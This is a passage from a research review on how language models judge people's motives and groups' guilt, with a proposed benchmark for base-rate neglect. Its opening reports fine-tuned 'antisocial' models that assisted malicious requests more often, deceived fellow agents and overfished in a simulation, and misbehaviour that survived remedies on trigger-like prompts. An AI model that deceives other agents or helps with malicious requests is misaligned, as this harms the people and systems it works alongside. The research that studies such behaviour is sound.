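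The antisocial models of Kumar and colleagues changed in both their beliefs about people and their own behavior. Their distrust depended on whether a person controlled the money, which suggests a belief about people. They also gave more help with malicious requests, averaging 0.27 on a scale from refusal to direct assistance, compared with 0.03 for the original model. In a simulated fishery, a single antisocial model placed among four ordinary ones overfished, planned in every run to mislead the others, and caused the stock to collapse before the end of the year. Training on misaligned-AI text produced little belief that users are exploiters, so the two changes don't always occur together. In Wu, Li and colleagues' models, too, beliefs about people shifted, but the models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions used to detect emergent misalignment, compared with 9% to 17%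 for models known to have it.

A hostile character can also be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, stopped the misbehavior on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the original training. A model might therefore give fair answers about humanity in most conversations and hostile ones in a few. Nobody seems to have asked an emergently misaligned model what share of people lie, steal or kill, which would show whether its beliefs about people have changed or only its attitude toward them.

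## Are models too harsh or too kind about humanity and its institutions?

People tend to underestimate how honest and civil others are, and language models learn from what people write. A model could therefore learn a gloomy view of humanity even if its prompt contains no shocking case. But in experiments that compared how models and people judged a whistleblower's motives, the models attributed more concern for others and less malice to the whistleblower than people did. Those experiments concern one individual, so they are only indirect evidence about views of humanity, and weaker evidence about views of institutions.

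### The belief that people are getting worse

The Roman historian Livy complained about the moral decline of his fellow citizens more than 2,000 years ago. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in 2019 as in 1949. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

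To find out whether respondents were right, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about current behavior that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether people had been mugged in the past year, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. If morality had been falling since the 1960s, the answers should have gotten worse. On average, the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

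They also cite an analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘Moral breakdown is a fake problem’*, the analysis covered 511 experiments over about six decades and found that cooperation had risen by 10%. Most people guess that it has fallen, even when they have an incentive to be accurate.

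Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about bad conduct but forget it faster than good conduct. Suppose someone hears about 60 bad acts and 40 good ones this year, so 40% of what people do seems good. Twenty years later, they have forgotten two-thirds of the bad acts and half of the good ones. That leaves 20 of each, so the past now seems 50% good. People appear to have become worse even though their conduct hasn't changed. On this account, people judge the present too harshly and the past too leniently.

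If that is right, the illusion should disappear for years that people can't remember. In one test, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.1 both for the year they were born and for 20 years before that, but 4.3 for 2021. In another test, participants thought the individuals they knew personally had improved over 15 years, while people in general had become worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that these results fit their explanation but don't prove it.

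People can also be wrong about a trend without judging humanity harshly. These participants thought people were getting worse, but their rating of 4.3 was still slightly above the middle of the scale.

Critics have challenged the paper, for example in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* One objection is that people's standards may have fallen along with their behavior, which would keep their answers the same over time even as behavior got worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions concern specific acts, and that the meaning of letting a stranger go ahead in line has hardly changed.

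But other evidence about behavior is mixed. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, describes field experiments in 24 American cities in which the share of people who helped a stranger fell from 53% in 1994 to 49% in 2005. In another experiment, Americans became less likely to mail a lost letter between 2001 and 2011, though Canadians did not. Mastroianni and Gilbert repeated one of their own surveys twice and got the same result, which confirms that people believe in a decline but not that the belief is false.

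### Lost wallets

Experiments with lost wallets provide a true rate of return to compare with people's guesses. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 wallets at public and private institutions in 40 countries. According to Scientific American, staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. When the researchers put $94.14 in the wallets in three of the countries, the figure rose to 72%. The University of Zurich reports that the public and many academic economists expected larger sums to make people less likely to return a wallet.

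People also underestimate how many wallets come back. Helliwell and colleagues compared experiments with surveys that asked how likely a stranger would be to return a lost wallet. In Toronto, respondents expected 23% of wallets to come back, and more than 80% did. In the 40-country experiment, the return rate was 1.8 times what respondents expected. That comparison is imperfect because researchers gave the wallets to employees at work, while the survey asked about strangers. But in Toronto, researchers dropped the wallets instead of giving them to employees. In a later test of 200 wallets in 20 North American cities, two-thirds came back, about double what American respondents expected.

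Respondents were better at judging which countries were more honest than at judging how honest each one was. Expected and actual rates in the 40-country experiment had a correlation of 0.62. A person or a model can therefore rank groups fairly well and still be much too pessimistic about all of them.

The same survey asked whether a police officer would return the wallet, and the answers closely followed how people rated their country's public institutions. Jamaica, Liberia, Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Kenya rank in the top ten for helping strangers but low for expecting the police to return a wallet, so people can apparently think poorly of an institution without thinking poorly of people in general. Helliwell and colleagues checked only the answers about strangers against experiments, so it isn't clear whether respondents were too harsh on the police.

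### How many people post abuse online?

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, tested something closer to judging a group by its worst members. In three studies of 1,090 Americans in total, everyone outside a control group estimated what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was 41%, but the true figure was 3.1%. Some participants also estimated that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had.

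Selection bias may explain much of the error on Reddit. The 3.1% of accounts that had posted toxic comments wrote about a third of all comments on the site, toxic or not. Each therefore wrote about 16 times as many comments as the average other account. For a comment picked at random, the odds that it came from one of these accounts are

(3.1 / 96.9) × 15.6 ≈ 0.5

which is a probability of one in three. Anyone who treats a sample of comments as a sample of users will overestimate the share of toxic users about elevenfold. In the first study, participants guessed that toxic accounts made up 38% of users and wrote 38% of comments. The second guess was nearly right, so they may have assumed that everyone posts about equally often.

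The size of the error depends on what counts as toxic. The 3.1% figure is based only on comments that software predicted nine in ten readers would find severely toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, 33% of accounts qualify, and a guess of 41% is not far off. But participants seem to have understood the strict definition. In the second study, they were good at identifying which of 20 comments met it, yet 177 of the 185 still overestimated the number of toxic accounts.

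Lee and colleagues also point out that people tend to overestimate small proportions of any kind, because they hedge their estimates toward the middle. If that is the cause, people might also overestimate how many users post something unusually generous.

In a third study, Lee and colleagues told some participants the true figures. Those participants felt better and saw slightly less moral decline in the country than the control group, who read about Reddit's history instead. But they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. Correcting people's prevalence estimates can therefore improve their accuracy without changing their judgment of humanity, perhaps because that judgment rests on much more than Reddit.

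### Why did the whistleblower do it?

Wu and Dreher (2026) found, in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, that models judged a whistleblower more kindly than people did, even though complaints about selfish strangers and moral decline are common in the kind of text models learn from. The study compared five models with 867 people. In its scenario, a physician bills an insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. People and models rated from 1 to 6 how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone.

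*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests the same scenario on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and four recent Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The table shows how far the models' ratings were above or below people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. The ranges cover the different models and the places where Dr Bauer reported it.

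| Motive | Five earlier models | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | +0.37 to +2.14 | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4 for the clinic and authorities; +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper |
| Concern for others | +0.59 to +2.40 | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Self-interest | −1.89 to −0.56 | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 |
| Intent to harm | −2.35 to −0.69 | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 |

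All ten models credited Dr Bauer with more concern, and suspected less malice and self-interest, than people did. The Claude results make it unlikely that this is limited to older or smaller models, although most of the Claude models answered without reasoning first.

The models were sometimes harsher than people. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma's ratings were 0.37 points lower than people's for duty and 0.85 points lower for concern for others. In Wu and Dreher's study, people rated Dr Bauer's moral character 1.23 points higher for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, the difference was between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Those three models exaggerated the moral contrast between the whistleblower and the bystander, much as models exaggerate the contrast between political parties.

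Part of the disagreement may be about who benefits. The statements about concern for others described Dr Bauer as wanting to help, support or assist "others", and keeping quiet helps the colleague who committed the fraud. On average, people rated silence as showing as much concern as reporting, while every model in Wu and Dreher's study rated reporting as showing more. The models may have interpreted "others" as patients or the insurer, while people also included the colleague. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave lower ratings for malice.

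### Reading motives inside a model

A model might rate malice low because little in its internal processing corresponds to malice, or because post-training taught it not to accuse people. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish between these explanations in Gemma, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Wu and Shi trained a "linear probe" for each motive, which is a weighted sum of those numbers that comes out high for texts with that motive and low for other texts. The training texts described 70 everyday events, such as reporting a problem to a landlord, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. Wu and Shi then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to rate Dr Bauer. They converted both the probe's reading and the rating itself to a common scale:

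Score = (reading − average for opposite motive) / (average for stated motive − average for opposite motive)

The two averages come from the training texts. A score of 1 matches the texts that state the motive, and 0 matches those that state its opposite. Wu and Shi used intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. The table gives the scores for the case in which Dr Bauer told the compliance office.

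| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The scores were similar when Dr Bauer went to the authorities. For the two bad motives, the internal readings were about as low as the ratings, so Gemma does not seem to register malice internally but leave it out of its ratings. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer higher on duty than people in texts that state outright that they acted from duty. The low ratings for bad motives and the high ratings for good ones therefore seem to have different causes.

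This conclusion depends on the probes working. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the internal reading for intent to harm rose to about 1. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest did worse, as a sentence about a rivalry for a job raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. That probe evidently misses some of what affects the rating, so its low reading is weaker evidence that the motive is absent.

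A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. Wu and Shi also tested the mechanism in only one model. They found no sign that post-training had lowered Gemma's internal readings for intent to harm, which were no higher in the pre-trained version. But the pre-trained version's ratings varied too little for a useful comparison.

Wu and Shi also changed the internal state directly, a technique called steering. They took the average internal state for texts with a given motive, subtracted the average for texts with the opposite motive, and added a multiple of the difference to Gemma's state just before it answered:

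New state = old state + α × (average for motive − average for opposite)

No single adjustment made Gemma judge Dr Bauer as people do. With α at 0.88, steering toward intent to harm brought Gemma's average rating of that motive to the human level, and its rating of self-interest almost to the human level. Steering toward self-interest had a similar effect on both ratings. But both adjustments also raised the rating for concern, which was already higher than people's. Gemma also rated duty higher than people did, and this was harder to correct. Steering away from duty made little difference until α reached about 0.8, and then the duty rating fell steeply. By the time it matched people's, the rating for concern was 0.81 points below theirs.

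### When models explain motives in their own words

Rating scales list motives that a model might not mention unprompted. Wu and Shi therefore used a similar scenario about an insurance employee named Stephan, whose behavior 201 people had explained in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

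Between 9% and 16% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at Stephan's colleagues. At most 1% of Gemma's did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added an equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair, it was 7% or less. Gemma seems to attribute malice only when the story gives a reason for it, whereas some people suspect malice without one.

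The inflated ratings for virtue did not carry over to the free answers. Whether Stephan reported the problem inside the company or to the regulator, 72% to 74% of people mentioned duty, compared with 35% of Gemma's answers. Gemma mentioned concern for others more often than people did when he reported it inside the company (87% against 49%), but less often when he reported it to the regulator (19% against 54%). Gemma's inflated ratings for duty may therefore reflect a tendency to agree with flattering statements it is given.

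The gap in malice may also be partly due to the length of the answers. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each of Gemma's answers. When Stephan went to the regulator, the average human answer mentioned about 1.6 of the four motives, and the average Gemma answer mentioned about 0.6. An answer that mentions fewer motives is less likely to include an unpleasant one.

### Rational people and cooperative models

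Wu and Shi compare their result with an earlier finding that models assume people are more rational than they are. That finding came partly from choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $7. A rational player picks the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In 9,831 such problems, people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational choice. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice. More recently, Priyadarshini reported on a study that found the same tendency in strategic games (*AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*).

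People share part of this assumption. When they infer what someone wants from that person's choices, they also treat the person as nearly rational, and the models' conclusions in that task closely matched people's.

Someone can also assume that people are rational without thinking well of them. A rational finder who cared only about their own gain would keep a lost wallet, especially one full of cash. Economists made this kind of mistake when they expected people to return fuller wallets less often. A model that overestimates how carefully people pursue their own interests could judge them to be more competent but less honest than they are.

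How models play games themselves is weaker evidence of what they think of people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve small open models play standard economic games against copies of themselves. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds. Ten of the models cooperated in at least 73%, and the other two in at most 7%. In a game about paying into a shared fund, people usually contribute less as the rounds go on, but seven of the eleven models with enough data contributed more at the end than at the start.

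Most of these models were more generous than people, but this behavior changed easily. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A model may also cooperate because it recognizes the game, or because it is playing against a copy that behaves as it does. How a model expects strangers to behave is more informative, and Kumar and colleagues' trust games showed that training can shift those expectations in either direction.

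### Kinder than people, but too kind?

The whistleblower experiments suggest that models are charitable, at least toward someone who does the right thing, but they don't show that models are too charitable. Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive to compare with the ratings, and the human ratings are only other people's guesses. In the wallet and Reddit studies, where researchers could check the guesses, people were too pessimistic. A model that suspects less malice than people do might therefore be closer to the truth. It might also be worse at recognizing whistleblowers who do have a grudge. Researchers would need evidence about the motives of real whistleblowers to decide between these possibilities.

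The evidence for misanthropy in ordinary models is weaker. The models whose outputs called for AI to enslave humans had been fine-tuned in a way that changed their character, and Kumar and colleagues' distrustful models had been given thousands of documents about exploitative users. Models underestimated the moral concerns of many non-Western countries but overestimated those of some Western ones, so that error doesn't show contempt for humanity as a whole.

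Kindness toward individuals doesn't necessarily make a model lenient toward institutions. Suppose that 40% of malicious accusations against an employer are false, compared with 5% of other accusations. Someone who thinks 15% of accusers are malicious should expect about 10% of all accusations to be false, while someone who thinks only 1% are malicious should expect about 5%. If the true figure is 15%, the second person thinks too well of the accusers, and will therefore trust accusations too readily and judge employers too harshly.

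The whistleblower studies don't test for base-rate neglect, because the scenario presents the fraud as a fact and neither study measured what models inferred from it about the clinic or physicians in general. A model that praises Dr Bauer could still judge the clinic corrupt because one of its physicians cheated an insurer, or honest because another spoke up.

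## How can this error be tested for?

To test for this error, researchers need to vary the example a model reads while holding constant everything that should decide its verdict. They also need to ask the model in separate questions how common the misconduct is and what the group deserves. Existing methods each supply part of this test. The design below combines them, but it is only a proposal and has no results yet.

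### What existing methods supply

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Each test pairs a control prompt with a nearly identical treatment prompt that adds something likely to trigger the bias. In the stereotyping test, a model has to make a decision that depends on knowing a certain group of people, and picks the characteristic that best describes them. Only the treatment names the group, such as Muslims. The test counts it as stereotyping if the model switches to a stereotypical characteristic once it knows the group. The score runs from −1 to 1:

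Score = ± (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers

The sign depends on the order of the options. GPT-4o scored 0.06, which is close to no stereotyping.

Paired prompts are a good way to isolate a bias, but this test contains no base rates, so a model that picks a trait because it is more common in the group gets the same score as one that relies on a false stereotype. The formula also gives a higher score to the same shift when it happens lower on the scale. On a seven-point scale, a move between 1 and 2 scores 0.5, while a move between 6 and 7 scores about 0.14. The stereotypes, which GPT-4o wrote, were mostly mild, so the test is only indirect evidence about moral condemnation.

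Another test in the collection is closer to a test of selection bias. It gives a model the percentage of good candidates in a pool that have some feature, such as 93%, and has it rate how useful the feature is for telling good candidates from bad ones. The control prompt adds that about as many of the bad candidates have it. GPT-4o scored 0.79, meaning it rated the feature as much more useful when the prompt described only the good candidates. But some of that difference is justified, because without information about the bad candidates, the feature could still matter. A better test would calculate how large the difference should be.

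Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, offer a way to measure how strongly a description suggests a group. They had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives fits the typical member of 58 groups, mostly professions. They averaged 20 ratings for each pair, divided by 100 and treated the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Suppose "kind" gets 0.9 for nurses and 0.3 for politicians. In a room with 5 nurses and 995 politicians, the odds that a kind person is a nurse are

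(5 / 995) × (0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 0.015

or a probability of about 1.5%.

To check the ratings, Beucler and colleagues had 50 North Americans rate 100 of the pairs. GPT-4's ratings predicted one person's ratings about as well as the average of four or five other people's did. The method also showed that widely used base-rate puzzles vary a lot in how strongly their descriptions suggest a group. Examples in a test of group verdicts could vary in the same way. An embezzling accountant fits a stereotype better than a violent one, so the embezzler might change a model's view of accountants more. Researchers could use such ratings to choose examples that fit stereotypes equally well, but the ratings are not true frequencies, because Beucler and colleagues prompted the models to reproduce common stereotypes, even unfounded ones.

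In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, but only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues argue that, because reasonable people disagree, most moral questions of any complexity have no single correct answer. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

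A test can detect unfair verdicts about a group by comparing a model's answers with each other. There is no agreed answer to how much condemnation a profession deserves if 5% of its members steal, but the verdict shouldn't change because a newspaper ran a different story about the profession. The model's estimate of how many members steal can be checked against records.

### A proposed design

The test would combine every version of four factors:

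| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Example | Shocking misconduct, admirable conduct, ordinary conduct |
| Label | "Typical" of the group, "atypical", no label |
| Stated share of members who offend | Low, high, not stated |
| Target | A real group, an invented group, an institution, humanity |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations. The labels are the ones Hamill and colleagues used for the welfare recipient and the prison guard.

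The prompt might describe an invented group, such as the 10,000 couriers of an imaginary city. In the shocking version, a newspaper reports that a courier stole a dying child's medicine and sold it. In the admirable version, a courier waded through a flood to deliver the medicine. In the ordinary version, a courier delivered some parcels and went home. The prompt also either says that an audit of all the couriers found that 1% of them stole something in the past year, gives the figure as 40%, or doesn't mention an audit.

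Every version of the prompt should state that the newspaper could have found each kind of story whether few or many couriers were thieves, so that the story is no evidence of how common theft is. Every version should also state that couriers' thefts range from loose change to urgently needed medicine. Otherwise, the shocking story would be new evidence of how serious the thefts can be, which could justify a harsher verdict. No version should mention the couriers' managers.

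Running the test would take five steps:

1. Write at least 20 sets of stories about different groups and offenses, and match them for how well they fit the group's stereotype.
2. Combine each set with the labels and the stated rates.
3. Ask for a prevalence estimate ("What percentage of the couriers stole something in the past year?") and, in a separate conversation, a group verdict ("From 0 to 100, how much condemnation do the couriers as a whole deserve?").
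4. Ask both questions together in a third conversation, in both orders, to find out whether answering one changes the other.
5. Repeat everything in several wordings.

With 20 sets of stories, four wordings and ten repetitions, each question needs 86,400 conversations. The number of stories matters more than the number of repetitions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) ran 1.35 million trials but based its margins of error on at most 18 moral dilemmas, because repeating the same few dilemmas reveals little about how a model would judge new ones.

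The test needs some changes for real groups, humanity and institutions. For a real group, the stated rate has to be true, or the model will have good reason to ignore it. Researchers can still vary the rate by changing the definition of the offense, as with the strict and looser definitions of a toxic Reddit comment. For humanity, they could use acts that experiments have measured, such as keeping a lost wallet. Judging an institution means judging whether its leaders tolerate misconduct, and one scandal can be good evidence that they do, so the correct change in the model's judgment may be well above zero.

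Some test prompts contain contradictory statements, such as that an audit found 1% of couriers steal and that a courier who steals is typical. Researchers can use these prompts to see which statement a model follows, but they shouldn't score the answers for accuracy.

### Measures

The first measure is the shift caused by the example. Researchers would calculate it separately for the prevalence estimate and the verdict:

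Shift = answer after the extreme example − answer after the ordinary example

For the newspaper stories, the correct shift is about zero. The second measure is how much of the shift survives when the prompt says the case was atypical:

Surviving share = shift with the "atypical" label / shift with no label

The third is how much the verdict depends on the base rate, with the same example in both prompts:

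Response to the base rate = verdict at the high rate − verdict at the low rate

The fourth compares bad and good examples:

Asymmetry = size of the shift after misconduct − size of the shift after admirable conduct

A model could do well on the first two measures by ignoring all evidence. The fifth measure, the distance from a correct update, therefore uses an example that should change the estimate. Suppose the prompt says that either 10% or 30% of the couriers steal, with equal probability, and that an inspector picked one courier at random. Before learning anything about that courier, the best estimate is 20%. If the courier turns out to be a thief, Bayes' rule gives

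P(30% steal | thief) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Best estimate = 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

If the courier turns out to be honest, the same calculation gives 18.75%. The distance is the model's estimate minus the correct one.

In this version, the thief should raise the estimate by 5 points and the honest courier should lower it by only 1.25. An asymmetry isn't always a sign of bias, because the rarer kind of conduct is stronger evidence. The newspaper stories avoid this ambiguity because neither kind of story should change the estimate.

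### Scoring an imaginary model

Suppose a model gives these average answers about the couriers when the stories have no label:

| Story | Estimated share of thieves, no audit | Verdict, no audit | Verdict, 1% steal | Verdict, 40% steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen medicine | 24% | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Ordinary day | 10% | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Delivery in the flood | 6% | 24 | 21 | 30 |

Without an audit, the theft raises the prevalence estimate by 14 points and the verdict by 30. The flood story lowers them by 4 and 6 points, so the asymmetry is 10 points for the estimate and 24 for the verdict. When the prompt calls the thief atypical, the model estimates 20% and gives a verdict of 54, so 71% of the shift in the estimate (10 of 14 points) and 80% of the shift in the verdict (24 of 30) remains.

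When the prompt includes an audit, the model repeats the audit's figure correctly, but the figure has little effect on its verdict. With the shocking story, raising the share of couriers who steal from 1% to 40% raises the verdict by only 15 points. When the audit puts the share at 1%, replacing the ordinary story with the shocking one raises the verdict by 30 points, twice as much. Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because the model already reports the share correctly.

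The model also errs by being too lenient. When 40% of couriers steal, the flood story lowers its verdict from 45 to 30. A test that used only shocking stories would not have detected this.

In the version with the inspector, suppose the model estimates 45% after a thief and 18% after an honest courier. The first estimate is 20 points too high and the second is less than a point too low. The thief raised the estimate by 25 points instead of the correct 5.

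### Groups that deserve condemnation

A model that answered "people vary" to every prompt and gave every group a verdict of 30 would show no shift or asymmetry, so it would look perfectly fair on those measures. It would fail on the response to the base rate, because its verdict would be the same whether 1% or 40% of couriers were thieves. The test should include groups that plainly deserve a harsh verdict, to expose such a model more clearly.

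One test could use an invented gang of debt collectors that admits only people who have beaten a debtor, and whose leaders order more beatings. Every member is an offender, so a low base rate can't excuse the gang. A model would pass if it rated the gang's wrongness at 90 and fail if it rated it at 30. A harder version would add a story about a member who paid a neighbour's hospital bill. Another would describe the beatings only in a dry official report, since a model that condemns groups because of vivid stories might be too lenient without one.

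The test also needs a case in which few members of an institution committed offences but its leaders are to blame. Suppose 0.1% of a school system's teachers abused pupils, and its directors moved them to other schools and hid the complaints for ten years. A model that defends the directors by pointing out that 99.9% of teachers did not abuse pupils is using an accurate base rate, but that rate is irrelevant to whether the directors did wrong.

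Researchers only need to agree on which verdicts should be harsher, not on an exact verdict for each group. The gang deserves a harsher verdict than the couriers, and couriers deserve a harsher one when 40% of them steal than when 1% do. About half the groups in the test should deserve condemnation, so that a model can't score well by always being harsh or always being mild.

### Sensitivity to wording

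A model might change its verdict when the story changes simply because it would do so after any change to the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They put each choice in 16 formats that differed in details such as punctuation, the order of the options and whether the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". The most consistent of the four models they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the choices. Changing the labels alone reversed about 20% of its answers.

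A habit such as always picking the same label can look like a moral value when a test's options are poorly balanced. In an earlier study of the same dilemma, some characteristics appeared under one label about three times as often as under the other, so a model with this habit seemed to have moral preferences. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of these apparent preferences disappeared.

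These models are old, and Oh and Demberg report that models did well when one option killed people and the other spared everyone. Wording may therefore matter less for the gang than for a group whose guilt is debatable. Researchers should still compare the shift between stories with the change that rewording alone produces. If the imaginary model's verdicts on the same story varied by 30 points between wordings, a 30-point difference between stories in a single wording would be weak evidence of the error.

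### Yes-or-no questions

Cheung and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with 490 people and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. The models' decisions therefore depended on how the question was phrased, even when the action was the same. A model with this habit would judge a profession favorably if asked "Is this profession corrupt?" and unfavorably if asked "Is this profession honest?"

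Huang studied the problem in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using pairs of questions with opposite meanings. Applied to group verdicts, let p₊ be how often a model condemns a group when "yes" means condemnation, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" means condemnation. Then

View of the group = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Pull toward "yes" = p₊ − p₋

If a model condemns the group 30% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its view is 0 (neutral) and its pull is −0.4 (a preference for "no"). If it were asked only one of the questions, it would seem to have an opinion.

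Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91. Huang also swapped the order of the printed options and found that −0.70 of this came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. Asking the question both ways would not have revealed this preference.

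Huang found that a model's preference for "no" was strongest when the model was nearly undecided and disappeared when the model was confident. A shocking story that makes a model more certain could therefore change the size of this bias as well as the verdict. Subtracting one answer from another to measure the shift removes the bias only if it is the same size in both answers.

A scale from 0 to 100 would be a good choice for the proposed test. When Huang used graded scales from −1 to 1, a model's answers typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent wordings. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. These classifications agreed well with the graded ratings (median correlation 0.87). Collecting both kinds of answer would let researchers check whether a shift in judgment appears in each.

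### Refusals that depend on the group

A model may also decline to judge some groups more often than others. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured the effect of such refusals in a game about two urns of coloured chips. Another participant reported the colour of a chip, and the model had to estimate how reliable the report was, then use it to work out which urn the chips came from. The reports were true 80% of the time, though the models weren't told this. A reliability of 50% makes a report worthless, so Arnold and colleagues counted that answer as declining to assess the participant.

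With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Luna declined to assess participants described as Black 46% of the time and those described as white 9% of the time. When it did assess them, it gave Black participants an average reliability of 85% and white participants 81%. The averages over all the sessions are

Black participants: 0.54 × 85% + 0.46 × 50% ≈ 69%

White participants: 0.91 × 81% + 0.09 × 50% ≈ 78%

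The model gave Black participants' reports less weight overall, but an analyst who discarded the 50% answers would conclude that it slightly favored them. The pattern varied between models. Claude Opus 5 never declined, and GPT-5.6-Terra declined slightly more often for white participants. Claude Fable 5.1 produced no answer for 66% of Black participants and 41% of white participants.

The game concerns trust in individuals, so it is indirect evidence about group verdicts, but the same thing could happen with them. If a model often refused to judge Muslims after a shocking story but readily judged bankers, its remaining answers about Muslims could seem unaffected by the story. Researchers should therefore report how often a model refuses in each combination, and check for a cluster of answers at exactly 50. Refusing isn't necessarily an error, since a model may have too little information,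 but it should refuse equally often when it has the same facts about different groups.

Researchers should also test each group under more than one name, because the name can change the model's response. When GPT-5.6-Luna declined to assess a "Black" participant, it mentioned race in 65% of its explanations. In Spanish, it mentioned race in 70% of them for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*. Researchers should also avoid telling the model that they will score its answers. When Arnold and colleagues told GPT-5.6-Luna this at low effort, without revealing which reports were true, it declined to assess nearly everyone.

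### Model judges and explanations

At this scale, another model will probably have to read the free answers. Model judges seem reliable at identifying the decision in an answer. In Huang's study, two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of answers, and disagreed only about whether the rest contained a decision at all.

Judging the quality of an explanation is harder, and nearly all the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' review that attempted it relied on people. An automated judge can make mistakes even on a narrower task. Pawar and colleagues' judge, for example, flagged generalizations that human checkers rejected. A judge that also neglects base rates might rate a harsh verdict as well-reasoned.

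The judge should therefore answer specific questions based on the criteria for an unjustified verdict, such as what share of the group the explanation assumes to be guilty and whom it blames. People should check a sample from every combination. Researchers can also swap the group's name in an explanation for another group's and see whether the judge's assessment changes.

A good explanation from a model doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its verdict. None of the papers Snoswell and colleagues reviewed had checked whether a model's stated reasons were its real ones. Arnold and colleagues found that models gave the same justification for reliability ratings ranging from 50% to 100%. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna said it had no independent information about a participant's honesty and answered 50%, while Claude Opus 5 said it had no track record for a participant and answered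 90%.

Comparing a model's verdicts across stories can partly check whether its explanations are complete. If adding the stolen medicine to the story raises the verdict by 30 points but the explanations mention only the audit, they have left out something that affected the verdict. Scoring the explanations can therefore supplement the comparison between stories but can't replace it.

### Agreement with the user

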